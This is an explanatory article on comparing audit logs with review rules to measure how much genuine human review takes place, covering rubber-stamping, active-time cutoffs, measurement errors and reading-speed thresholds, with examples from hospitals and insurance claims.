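# Using system logs to measure how much human review actually takes place

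## Why logs are compared with review rules

Many laws, contracts and company procedures require a person to read, check or judge something before it takes effect. For example, a nurse checks a dose, an engineer approves a change to a program, or an insurance examiner signs off the refusal of a claim. The usual evidence of this required review is a form with the word "reviewed" and a name. If the reviewer used software, there is often also an audit log, which records who did what to which item and when. The form for a forty-page insurance file may be marked "reviewed" even though the log shows that the reviewer had the file open for fourteen seconds.

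Researchers and auditors compare system logs with review rules to find out how much review takes place. An approval given without the required examination, known as rubber-stamping, looks the same in the records as any other. The difference matters wherever a human check serves as a safeguard, and it matters more as software makes more of the proposals that people approve. Some laws also require an organisation to show that the check was real. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring human oversight does not prove that it took place, and that an auditor has to look at the time spent on reviews, the rate of rejections and the reasons for them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies this point to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It argues that an agent has more autonomy in practice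 than the firm's policy gives it if the person who must approve its actions does so as a formality.

### Work on paper and work in practice

In ergonomics, the study of people at work, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams define work-as-imagined as our ideas of how people should do a job to get the intended result, and work-as-done as the job in the direct experience of those who do it. These terms let an observer describe the difference without insisting that one side is right. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) discusses another term, work-as-disclosed, for what people say or write about work, which includes signatures, ticked checklists and interview answers. An organisation that compares its signed forms with its procedure is comparing work-as-disclosed with work-as-imagined, and it may learn very little about what anyone did.

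Shorrock gives several reasons why accounts of work differ from the work actually done. The person reporting may not know the work well, may find the technical details hard to explain, or may fear the consequences of disclosing them. Fear matters most when people report on their own compliance, because saying "I did not check" means admitting that they broke the rule.

Video from operating theatres gives an idea of how large the difference can be. At a Copenhagen hospital, surgical teams go through a 28-item safety checklist in three phases, and a nurse ticks off the items in the electronic record. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 45 operations and counted an item as done if somebody in the room said it aloud at the right stage. Teams completed an average of 47% of the items by this measure, compared with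 89% in the electronic record. The closing phase took place in 80% of operations according to the video and 93% according to the record. The video standard is strict, because a nurse who silently looked up the patient's allergies would get no credit, but the checklist exists partly to make the team say these things aloud.

Medical notes show a similar pattern. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient encounters. Observation or audio recordings corroborated only 38.5% of the symptom groups the doctors recorded asking about and 53.2% of the body systems they recorded examining. An observer can miss a glance that a doctor would call an examination, and Berdahl and colleagues concluded only that some notes may not represent what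 the doctors did.

Requiring a second signature does not necessarily improve review. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes a rule that two registered nurses must sign for each medicine, and concludes that the second check had become "performative at best". A review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed more than 90% of required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Counting signatures on those wards would have shown high compliance but not how few checks were independent.

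Interviews can also mislead, because people misjudge their time even when they have nothing to hide. In a survey reported in *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, respondents' average estimate of their after-hours time in the record system was more than five hours higher than the average in the usage logs. Part of the gap may be email and other digital chores that respondents counted but the logs did not record.

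### What a log entry contains

Hospital logs are the most studied, though they were created for another purpose. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces them to American privacy law, which requires hospitals to record who looks at patients' files. The software writes the entries as people use it, so no observer has to time the work and reviewers don't choose what to report.

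*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* defines an entry as a single row with four parts: the worker's identifier, the patient's identifier, the action and the time. The actions can be very fine. Its examples include a worker selecting the medications tab of a patient's chart. Outside medicine the patient becomes a claim, a file or a block of code. Three invented lines from an insurer's log might look like this:

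| User | Item | Action | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| assessor_07 | claim 5521 | SUBMITTED FOR APPROVAL | 2026-03-04 09:12:40 |
| reviewer_31 | claim 5521 | CLAIM SUMMARY OPENED | 2026-03-04 13:47:05 |
| reviewer_31 | claim 5521 | APPROVED | 2026-03-04 13:47:19 |

Entries like these can answer questions that people can't reliably answer from memory. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* gives the example of whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours after a colleague wrote it. For the same reason, a New York court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trails of a dead patient's records in *Gilbert v. Highland Hosp* (2016), a malpractice case. The law firm Marshall Dennehey explains that the dispute depended on who had opened the chart, what they saw and when.

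Logs are much better evidence of opening and reading, which happen inside the software, than of talking, looking or thinking. JD Supra, a legal publisher, describes a case over the death of a twin shortly before delivery. The nurse said that she had watched the fetal heart monitor vigilantly for her whole eight-hour shift, but the mother said that she had seen the nurse only once or twice. The audit trail showed that the nurse had made most of her entries at the end of the shift. This casts some doubt on her account but doesn't show that she was absent, since a nurse can watch throughout a shift and write it up at the end. The Copenhagen ticks have the same limitation. If a nurse ticks a box, a log can record the tick and its time, but not whether anyone did what the box describes.

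Within those limits, the method is well established. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) identified 102 articles from two and a half years that used event logs to measure how health records were used.

### Four measures of review

Most studies of review effort use one or more of four measures, all of which can be calculated from the three lines above.

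| Measure | Definition | Question it can answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | How long an item, such as an alert or a page, stays on the screen before the user dismisses or leaves it | Was this item visible for long enough to read? | 14 seconds for the claim summary |
| Approval latency | The time from the submission of a request to the decision on it, including the wait in the queue | How long did the request take to get an answer? | 4 hours, 34 minutes and 39 seconds |
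| Open-to-decision time | The time from the reviewer's first opening of the item to the decision | How much time was there for reading before the decision? | 14 seconds |
| Click trace | The ordered list of screens, records and buttons that the reviewer opened or pressed | Which material did the reviewer open, and in what order? | Claim summary, then approval |

Dwell time and open-to-decision time are the same here only because the reviewer opened a single page. If she had moved to the medical report after six seconds, the summary's dwell time would have been six seconds, but the open-to-decision time would still have been fourteen.

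Approval latency is the easiest of the four to obtain, but also the easiest to misread, because it includes the time a submission waits before the reviewer opens it. Waiting made up nearly all of the four and a half hours, which could be mistaken for a thorough review. The wait can be subtracted only if the system logs when the reviewer first opens the submission, and many systems do not. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) could time judges' review of search warrants because Utah's system does log this. Even without that record, latency gives an upper limit on review time. If an approval comes twenty seconds after the submission, the reviewer spent at most twenty seconds on it, unless she had seen the material beforehand.

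A record of clicks can show whether a reviewer looked beyond an alert, which viewing time alone cannot. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors opened. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of them. When they did not, the alert stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds, which may be enough for a short message. A missing click does not prove neglect either, since most of the alerts only gave information. Doctors opened the record after 28.1% of those, compared with 54.8% of the alerts that recommended a medication.

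### The comparison in three steps

According to *Safety analysis over time*, any safety analysis begins by comparing what happened with what ideally should have happened. Airline investigators even look into differences in the order in which mechanics replace bolts. For review work, the comparison has three steps.

To compare a review rule with a log, the rule has to be restated in terms of actions the log could record. For example, "The reviewer shall consider the medical evidence" might become a requirement that the reviewer open the medical report before deciding and keep it open long enough to read it. Logs can't record whether the reviewer considered the evidence, so the restated rule covers only a necessary condition. A reviewer who opened the report may still have failed to consider it, but one who never had access to it in any form cannot have considered it.

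Logs give only an estimate of what was done, because they err in both directions. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that the activity log it discusses misses the time doctors spend on the department's tracking board, a screen that lists results across many patients. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* warns of the opposite error, in which minutes spent talking to a patient between two clicks count as time at the computer. The best check is to have an observer time the same work and compare the results with the log.

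In the invented case, the log records no opening of the medical report and a total of fourteen seconds on the case. The seriousness of this departure from the review rules depends on how often it happens, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether other evidence points the same way. One possible source of evidence is how often the reviewer overrides the system, meaning decides against its warning or recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process. This argument is persuasive over a long run of cases but much less so over a short one. If a machine has an independent 1% chance of error in each case, there is about a 60% chance that a run of fifty contains no errors, and a careful reviewer would then approve all fifty.

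### Why a gap needs an explanation

*Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* argues that some gap between rules and practice will always exist because people will always adapt protocols to local conditions. The fourteen seconds on claim 5521 could have at least five explanations, which call for different responses.

The reviewer may simply have hurried. Most people give this explanation, and it is the only one of the five that a reprimand would obviously address. She may also have had too much to do. With 300 files in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, however conscientious she is. The nurses who signed for each other's medicines gave a shortage of people and time as one of their reasons. Overload should be visible in the same log as a long queue and a high number of decisions per hour.

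A gap between the logs and the rule may also mean that nobody could follow the rule. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study of the US Army, cites a 2002 count in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks before deployment. Officers could rarely report the shortfall, so they signed for training that had not happened. When every reviewer in a department falls short by a similar margin, it makes sense to question the rule before the reviewers. According to earlier work cited in *When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies*, strictly following an inflexible procedure can make a task inefficient or even impossible.

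Shortcuts based on expertise are harder to judge. A nurse on the children's wards asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably correct on most days, but skipping the process is also how she would miss a changed dose. *Guideline developers are not the only experts* makes a stronger case for taking shortcuts. Experienced primary care doctors can often tell which patients are safe to send home without a full set of vital signs, and requiring the full set for everyone would send some healthy people for further tests. One person interviewed for the paper explained the paperwork by saying "people want every box ticked. Because someone will audit it".

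Finally, the log may not show what actually happened. The reviewer may have read the medical report on paper or in another program that keeps its own log, or a colleague may have pressed the button while she was signed in. These possibilities are fairly easy to check, and an auditor should do so before asking the reviewer to explain the fourteen seconds.

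## Turning logged events into minutes of review

The log for claim 5521 had only one gap to measure, the fourteen seconds between opening the summary and approving the claim. A longer review leaves dozens of entries separated by pauses of different lengths, and the log doesn't record what the reviewer did during those pauses. If three minutes pass without an entry, she may have been reading a long report or making coffee. Any figure for minutes of review therefore depends on a rule about which pauses to count.

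### From entries to active time

To calculate review time, the analyst usually groups the log entries by user and item, sorts each group by time, and measures the gap between each entry and the next. She then adds up the gaps that do not exceed an inactivity cutoff, which is the longest gap that still counts as work. The total, called active time, estimates how long the reviewer worked on the item.

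Suppose a reviewer's log entries on one file come at 0, 4, 30, 34, 200 and 205 seconds. The table applies three cutoffs to the five gaps and counts any gap longer than the cutoff as zero.

| Gap | Length in seconds | 5-second cutoff | 45-second cutoff | 5-minute cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 to 30 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 30 to 34 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 34 to 200 | 166 | 0 | 0 | 166 |
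| 200 to 205 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Active time | | 13 | 39 | 205 |

The same six entries give a review time of 13 seconds, 39 seconds or almost three and a half minutes. Most of the difference comes from the 166-second gap, and the log doesn't show whether the reviewer was reading during it.

Smaller choices also change the result. The last gap is exactly five seconds long, so a rule that counts only gaps shorter than five seconds gives 8 seconds instead of 13. A timer that runs until the cutoff also counts the first five seconds of each long gap, which gives 23 seconds. According to the 2022 review by Rule and colleagues, some researchers look for any activity in blocks of one or five minutes. If every block with an entry counts in full, the example comes to two minutes with one-minute blocks and five minutes with a five-minute block, which is longer than the whole session.

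Switching between files causes another problem. Suppose a reviewer opens file A, turns to file B after ten seconds and returns to A a minute later. An analyst who looks only at the entries for A finds a gap of 70 seconds and, with a five-minute cutoff, counts all of it as work on A. A safer method is to put all of the reviewer's entries in time order first, then assign each gap to the file she was using when the gap began.

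With a five-second cutoff, the reviewer of claim 5521 has an active time of zero because her only gap lasted fourteen seconds, and that figure is obviously too low. Open-to-decision time needs no cutoff and gives an upper limit for a review done in one sitting and entirely within the software. An auditor can report both times, using active time as the low estimate and stating its cutoff.

### What American hospitals have to record

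Hospitals keep audit logs because of a privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), according to *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020). Since 2005 its Security Rule has required healthcare organisations to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patients' data. Federal rules released in 2014 also required certified record systems to follow a technical standard for audit logs.

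The standard requires systems to log only a few types of action, which *EHR audit logs* (Adler-Milstein, Adelman and colleagues, 2020) lists as adding, deleting, changing, querying, printing and copying. This is enough to catch an employee who looks up a neighbour's test results, because it doesn't matter how long he looked. But the list doesn't include reading or closing a page, so anyone who wants to know how long a user spent on a page has to infer it from the user's next logged action.

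A sample log in the 2020 review by Rule and colleagues shows how uncertain the inference can be. A user views a patient's summary at 13:05:32, and her next logged action is viewing the same summary again at 13:13:32. She may have studied the summary for eight minutes, or left her desk and reopened it when she came back. A five-minute cutoff counts none of this gap as time spent, while a ten-minute cutoff counts all eight minutes.

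### The cutoffs in use

Epic and Cerner, two of the largest American suppliers of health record software, use very different rules for counting active time. Epic's timer stops after five seconds without activity, and *Association Between Proficiency and Efficiency in Electronic Health Records Among Pediatricians* lists mouse movement, clicks, scrolling and keystrokes as activity. According to *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics*, this is meant to exclude time when a clinician has the record open but is doing something else. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* used Epic's rule to measure the work of 200,081 physicians at 396 organisations.

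Cerner counts time as active if logged events come less than 45 seconds apart. It also counts any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. The 2022 review by Rule and colleagues originally omitted the 45-second rule, which a *Correction* (2022) added.

A cutoff only makes sense for the kind of log it was designed for. Baxter, Apathy and colleagues (2021) note in *Measures of electronic health record use in outpatient settings across vendors* that vendors often calculate their measures from more detailed logs than the audit log that federal rules require. Epic's five-second cutoff can suit a log that captures every mouse movement, but it would discard nearly all reading time in an audit log that records only when pages are opened. An insurer that applied it to entries like those for claim 5521 would wrongly conclude that almost none of its examiners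 read anything.

Even when mouse movements count as activity, a five-second inactivity cutoff can undercount reading time, because a person can easily look at a dense page for ten seconds without touching the mouse. In an American Medical Association article, Christine Sinsky said that each of the two vendors' measures used in one study might underestimate the total time physicians spend in the health record.

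Researchers who set their own cutoffs have mostly chosen longer ones. The 2022 review by Rule and colleagues found cutoffs of 30 seconds, 45 seconds, one minute, 90 seconds and five minutes. Only 34 of the 58 articles that measured active time explained how they defined it or cited an article that did. Researchers built their own time measures in 17 studies, and only three pairs of these used both the same definition of activity and the same unit, such as minutes per day. A hospital that finds its doctors spend less time on charts than doctors in a published study may simply have used a shorter cutoff.

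Some researchers test whether their choice of cutoff affects their results. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2019) studied doctors in training at Stanford. According to the 2020 review by Rule and colleagues, this team varied the cutoff from five to ten minutes, and neither they nor the three other teams that ran such tests reported a significant change in results. These findings apply only to the range of cutoffs tested. In the worked example, raising the cutoff from five minutes to ten also changes nothing, but raising it from five seconds to five minutes multiplies the active time by almost sixteen.

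*Metrics for assessing physician activity using electronic health record log data* (Sinsky, Rule and colleagues, 2020) proposed seven standard measures. Five are times: total time in the record, work outside scheduled hours, and time on notes, on prescriptions and on the inbox. These are expressed per eight hours of scheduled patient time, so that a doctor with a half-day clinic can be compared with one who works a full day. A sixth measure is the share of orders to which other team members contributed. None of the seven is time spent reading the patient's chart, which is the measure closest to a required review. However, 23 of the 102 articles in the 2022 review reported it.

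An error in active time can also distort the seventh measure, undivided attention. This measure is the length of a clinic session minus the time in the record, divided by the length of the session. If a doctor spends one hour of a four-hour session in the record, the measure is 75%. If she also reads silently from the screen for half an hour, during pauses that the timer leaves out, the true figure is 62.5%. The calculation still gives 75% because it counts the silent reading as attention to patients.

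### Checks against observers

Few researchers check their log-based estimates against direct observation. In the 2020 review by Rule and colleagues, 19 of 85 studies checked their measures in any way, and nine of those used direct observation. In the 2022 review, eight of 102 articles reported a check, and only one compared logs with screen recordings. One article cited Cerner's comparison of logs with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems. This would be one of the largest such comparisons, but its results had not been published when the review appeared.

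The few published error figures for log-based time estimates are large for short tasks. One study in the 2020 review overestimated the time spent in the record per visit by 43%, with 4.3 minutes in the log against 3.0 observed. Another underestimated it by 33%, or 0.8 minutes. Estimates of the length of a whole appointment were somewhat more accurate, with errors of +4%, −14% and +29%. Reviews of single claims or alerts are mostly short, so errors in timing them are probably closer to those for time spent in the record.

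*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports both the average and the spread of the errors in logged times. Observers timed events during 101 visits, and the researchers subtracted the log's time from the observer's. For physicians logging in, the difference averaged −0.2 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5 (76 visits). For logging off, it averaged 0.3 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.9 (72 visits). The averages are close to zero, but the errors vary widely between visits. If the login and logoff errors were independent, the error in the length of a single session would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 minutes, roughly ten times the length of the whole review of claim 5521.

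Some of that spread may come from the observers, who missed more than a quarter of the physicians' log-ins and log-offs, while the log had all of them. If one clock stamped both entries, the interval between them is accurate, so the spread doesn't mean that the fourteen seconds could be off by two minutes. Observation instead tests whether the entries mark the beginning and end of the work.

An average error in logged times can be corrected if it is stable. Adler-Milstein and colleagues describe a study of primary care in which doctors usually opened the record soon after entering the room and logged out on leaving. Visit lengths from the log were on average two minutes shorter than those timed by an observer and three minutes shorter than those from audio recordings. Face-to-face visits averaged 15 minutes in the log, and adding three brought this to 18, in line with earlier research. The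 correction works for an average over 2.8 million visits but not for a single visit, because the doctor may have opened the record at the door or never opened it.

A method that works for one group may also fail for another. *Factors Associated With Electronic Health Record Usage Among Primary Care Physicians* measured the work of paediatricians at a children's hospital with a method that other researchers had checked by watching 14 family doctors. Paediatricians may pause, talk and type differently, and 14 is a small sample even for family doctors.

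Some recent work combines observation with logs. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026) used observers to record what emergency doctors did during their shifts, and used logs only to measure work in the record for up to 48 hours afterwards. Observers could therefore capture the shift, when much of the work happens away from the computer, while logs covered the hours when following doctors would be impractical. Such combinations are still unusual. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, a review of research on paperwork, counted 28 studies that used logs to measure time but only two that combined several ways of collecting data.

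Asking people soon after the event is cheaper than watching them. Adler-Milstein and colleagues describe a measure that detects orders placed on the wrong patient by searching the log for any order that a clinician withdraws within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Researchers promptly interviewed the clinicians and confirmed 170 of 223 suspected errors. An auditor could likewise find very short reviews in the log and ask the reviewer the same day what she had read and where. Her answer would still have the weaknesses of self-report.

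### Errors sorted by direction

Some errors make the estimate of review time too long, some make it too short, and a few can do either.

| Source of error | Usual effect | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Window open but unattended | Too long | Times of screen locks, location badges |
| Several files open at once | Too long | Assign each second to one file only |
| Entries that the software makes by itself | Too long | Keep only entries that a user's action caused |
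| Reading without clicks | Too short | Observe or record a sample of reviews |
| Paper copies and second screens | Too short | Entries for printing, logs of other programs |
| Phone calls and conversations | Too short | Call records |
| Reading done by an assistant | Too short | The assistant's own entries |
| Clocks that disagree | Either | Durations below zero |
| Shared logins | Either | One user active at two computers |
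| New software version | Either | A sudden change for all users on one date |

A cutoff limits the error from an unattended window, because only absences shorter than the cutoff count as work. Without one, the error is limited only by the computer's automatic logout or lock. Adler-Milstein and colleagues give the example of a record system that logs out a user after five idle minutes. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (2026), a trial of software that helps clinicians write notes, workstations locked after 15 minutes. Researchers at two emergency departments, in New York and Phoenix, gave clinicians radio tags that tracked their location, then matched the tags to the log to see whether a doctor was at a workstation or with a patient.

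The periods when records are open can also overlap. In one trial that Adler-Milstein and colleagues describe, about half of the 3,356 clinicians could keep up to four patients' records open at once. Those in the emergency department placed a third of their orders with all four open. If an analyst adds up how long each record stayed open, one minute at the desk can be counted as four minutes of review.

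Entries the software generates itself are easier to overlook. Rule and colleagues note in their 2022 review that logs may include events internal to the system, such as a server's response to a request for data. If a page refreshes itself every 30 seconds and the system logs each refresh, a 45-second inactivity cutoff will count the reviewer's whole lunch break as work.

Researchers worry more about the opposite error, that measures miss some use of the record. In the 2022 review, 17 articles argued that current measures may underestimate use, and six that they may overestimate it. These counts reflect opinions rather than measured errors, but many of the 17 gave a reason that applies directly to review work, which is that reading produces few clicks. A measure that suits writing can therefore be a poor measure of checking. The 2026 trial of note-writing software timed active editing and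 left out the time between the last keystroke and the clinician leaving the editor. This sensibly excludes time when a clinician has stopped typing to talk to a patient, but it would also exclude time spent reading the whole note after the last correction and before signing it.

Measurements of review time can also miss work on other material. Baxter and colleagues point out that dealing with a message may require work elsewhere in the record, or a phone call that the log doesn't record, while vendors count only the time on the inbox screens. Some researchers have instead counted all the time between opening a message and answering it, which includes the extra work but also any interruptions. The same choice arises with insurance claims when an examiner leaves the claim file to look up the policy or call the treating doctor.

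If an assistant reads the forty pages and briefs the examiner for two minutes, the examiner's own log will show very little. More accurate timing can't settle whether this counts as a review, because that depends on whether the rule lets her rely on someone else's reading. An auditor should check the rule before adding the assistant's minutes to the total.

Clock errors matter most for short reviews. Suppose the reviewer's computer had recorded the opening of claim 5521 and a central server had recorded the approval. If the computer's clock ran 20 seconds slow, the 14-second review would appear to last 34 seconds. If it ran 20 seconds fast, the approval would appear to come six seconds before the opening. A negative duration is obviously wrong, but 34 seconds looks like an ordinary review. Coarse timestamps also distort short reviews. A log that keeps only hours and minutes would show the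 same 14 seconds as either zero or one minute.

When two people share a login, the log records their activity under one name. One person's clicks can fill the other's pauses, so the account appears to be in continuous use. They can also make a review look shorter than it was. If an analyst assigns each gap to the last file used, she stops counting the first person's reading time as soon as the second person opens something else. Recording which computer was used would help to separate the two people, and without that information the analyst may not be able to tell whose time she is measuring. The sample log in the 2020 review by Rule and colleagues includes a column for the computer.

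Changes in software can look like changes in behaviour. If an update starts to log scrolling, everyone's active time goes up although nobody reads for longer. If it renames an action, the analyst's list may no longer match that action, and its minutes go uncounted. Researchers and administrators have complained that vendors change their measures without notice, according to the 2022 review by Rule and colleagues. When a reviewer's time drops, an auditor should check whether the software changed and whether her colleagues' times fell on the same day before concluding that she has become careless.

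## Deciding how long a review should take

Even a perfectly accurate log shows only how long a review took. Fourteen seconds may be enough to approve a change of address, but it is not enough to read a forty-page medical file. Before an auditor can call a review too short, she needs an estimate of how long it should have taken. She can calculate one from reading speed, borrow a method from educational testing, compare reviewers with each other, or time experts on the same task.

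### Reading speed

If a rule requires someone to read a document, reading speed gives the minimum plausible time, which is the shortest time in which a person could have done the required review:

minimum plausible time = number of words ÷ words per minute

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. On average, adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. Earlier researchers usually gave 300 as the normal speed, and people used that figure to estimate how long contracts and legal cases take to read. A 3,000-word file takes 10 minutes at 300 words per minute and 12.6 minutes at 238.

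For most review work, 238 words per minute is probably too fast. The participants were mainly university students, and in one study that also tested other adults, the students averaged 248 words per minute and the others 218. Brysbaert left out studies in which people proofread or studied a text for facts, although an examiner who looks for contradictions in a file does something close to both. Long words also slow readers down, so he suggests multiplying 238 by 4.6 and dividing by the average number of letters per word. For a file with an average of 5.4 letters per word, this gives 203 words per minute, but in an earlier experiment, people reading texts with words of that length managed only 182.

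The table applies several speeds from Brysbaert's review to the same 3,000-word file. The figures for skimming and scanning are estimates by Carver, a reading researcher who thought that people switch between distinct speeds depending on their purpose. Brysbaert found good evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning.

| Kind of reading | Words per minute | Time for 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
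| Reading to recall the text later | 100 | 30 minutes |
| Difficult text, in one experiment | 182 | 16.5 minutes |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 12.6 minutes |
| Fast end of the normal range | 300 | 10 minutes |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 6.7 minutes |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 4.6 minutes |

The right reading speed depends on what the auditor wants to show. To plan staffing, she should use 238 words per minute or less. To claim that a reviewer can't have read a file, she should use 650, which makes it hard to object that the reviewer reads fast. If the log records two minutes for a 3,000-word file, the reviewer would have had to read 1,500 words per minute. Open-to-decision time is safer for this comparison than active time, which can miss silent reading.

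A review time below the minimum is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read the whole file on screen, but a longer time doesn't show that she read any of it.

The word count needs as much care as the reading speed. Brysbaert points out that anyone who reads only the 196-word abstract of his 35,000-word article "reads" at 42,000 words per minute if the whole article is counted. If the rule lets an examiner rely on a summary, only the words of the summary count. At 238 words per minute, the reviewer could have read about 55 words in the fourteen seconds on claim 5521. That is enough for a very short summary, but forty pages of 300 words each would have taken her 50 minutes. The count should also exclude standard wording that she already knows. If 1,800 of the 3,000 words are the insurer's usual policy terms, the remaining 1,200 take five minutes.

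An auditor can do the same calculation for the sworn statements that judges read before they sign search warrants, and software teams use a similar measure, the amount of code inspected per hour. The calculation doesn't work for X-rays, photographs or tables of numbers, which nobody reads word by word.

### Why people understand less when they skim

Readers take in text when their eyes stop briefly, about four times per second, and they see only seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. Brysbaert repeats a rough calculation by Seidenberg, another reading researcher, that 240 stops a minute at seven letters each cover 1,680 letters, or 280 words if each word takes up six characters including the space. By the same arithmetic, someone who gets through 1,500 words per minute sees less than a fifth of the text clearly.

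*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reports that skimming can be two to four times as fast as ordinary reading, but that skimmers understand less. Rayner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can go from about 250 words per minute to between 500 and 750 and still understand the text as well. The website Education Progress cites a laboratory maximum of about 800 words per minute. Brysbaert describes one participant who reached 1,652 and still answered most questions correctly, but she was reading paragraphs of only about 100 words, which took her around four seconds each. People can't keep up such speeds for a whole file.

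A reviewer might still do well by skimming if she could pick out the parts that matter. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, tested this by giving 32 students enough time to read about half of a magazine article of just over 3,000 words. Each student skimmed one whole article and read only the first or second half of another at normal speed. Skimming improved their memory for the important ideas, but not for minor details or for conclusions they had to draw from the text. In a second experiment, skimming was no better than reading the first or second half of every paragraph.

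The students who skimmed spent more time on early pages, the tops of pages and the beginnings of paragraphs. That is sensible for a magazine article, which usually puts the main point first. In a claim file, the date that decides the case may be in the last line of a laboratory report, and the examiner has to infer that it contradicts the application form. Skimming did not improve that kind of inference. An examiner who spends five minutes on 3,000 words may therefore know what the claim is about without having checked it.

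### Thresholds from educational testing

Researchers who study tests have a similar problem with people who click through the questions without trying. They can ask test takers about their effort afterwards, but some will exaggerate it, and a single answer at the end can't show when they stopped trying. In 2005 Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response time effort, which uses the time spent on each question:

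response time effort = questions answered no faster than the threshold ÷ all questions

A reviewer's score counts cases instead of questions. If she spends at least the threshold time on 28 of 40 cases, her score is 0.70. A case one second above the threshold counts the same as one that took an hour. Ignoring the extra time is partly justified, because slower reading is not always better. In an eye-tracking study that Brysbaert describes, people who read straight through a text at 231 words per minute wrote better summaries than those who did so at 133.

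The results depend on the threshold, which researchers have set in different ways. The simplest is a fixed number of seconds, such as three for every question. This is easy to explain but suits only items of similar length. One minute, for example, would be too strict for a one-paragraph request and far too lenient for a 3,000-word file.

Another method is to set the threshold at a percentage, such as 10%, of the average review time for each type of item. If reviewers spend an average of 12 minutes on a type of claim, the threshold is 72 seconds. This threshold adjusts to the length of the work, but it also falls when everyone speeds up. If the average drops to two minutes, the threshold drops to 12 seconds, and the fourteen-second review of claim 5521 passes.

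The third method starts from a chart of how many responses took each length of time. When some people guess and others try, the chart often has a narrow peak at a few seconds and a broader one at longer times. The threshold is the lowest point between them. This method fails if nearly everyone reads the files or nearly everyone skips them, because the chart then has only one peak. It also takes many responses to tell a real dip from chance.

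Researchers checked these thresholds by looking at how often the fast answers were correct. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who picks at random is right about 25% of the time. Several studies found that very fast answers were about as accurate as random ones, which supports the view that the people giving them had not worked on the question. Wise and Kong also found such answers throughout tests without time pressure, not only at the end, where people running out of time might guess to improve their scores.

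The same check is much harder for reviews. If 95% of claims deserve approval, a reviewer who approves every claim unread is right 95% of the time, and her quick decisions look as accurate as a careful colleague's. The auditor would have to use cases with known errors and compare how many the reviewer caught in reviews shorter than the threshold and in longer ones. Without such a check, a score of 0.70 shows only that 12 of the 40 reviews were shorter than the threshold.

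Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, note another limitation of response time effort, which is that it suits multiple-choice questions that the test taker must answer before moving on. But a reviewer can usually leave a file, ask a colleague about it and come back the next day. Her last visit may take ten seconds because she read everything on the first. An auditor therefore has to add up the time from all visits to a case before comparing the total with the threshold.

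Reading speed can be used to set a separate threshold for each case. At 650 words per minute, a 1,000-word file takes 1.5 minutes to read and a 3,000-word file takes 4.6, so a three-minute review is long enough for the first but not the second. This threshold doesn't fall when all reviewers speed up, and the score still summarizes a reviewer's whole month in one number.

### Comparison with other reviewers

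An auditor can also compare a reviewer's times with her colleagues' on similar cases. Suppose five examiners handle the same type of claim, with median times of 11, 12, 12, 13 and 3 minutes. The last examiner stands out. This comparison doesn't require counting words, so it also works for X-rays and tables. If all five use the same software and the auditor applies the same inactivity cutoff, many of the errors in active time affect everyone alike and matter less to the comparison.

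The difficult part is deciding which cases are similar. An examiner may be fast because she handles renewals that a colleague checked thoroughly last year, or because she is new and her supervisor sends her the simple claims. At a minimum, the auditor should match cases by type, length and money at stake. If the software assigns claims at random, differences in case mix should even out over a few hundred claims. Medians are safer than averages because a single file left open over lunch can add an hour to someone's total.

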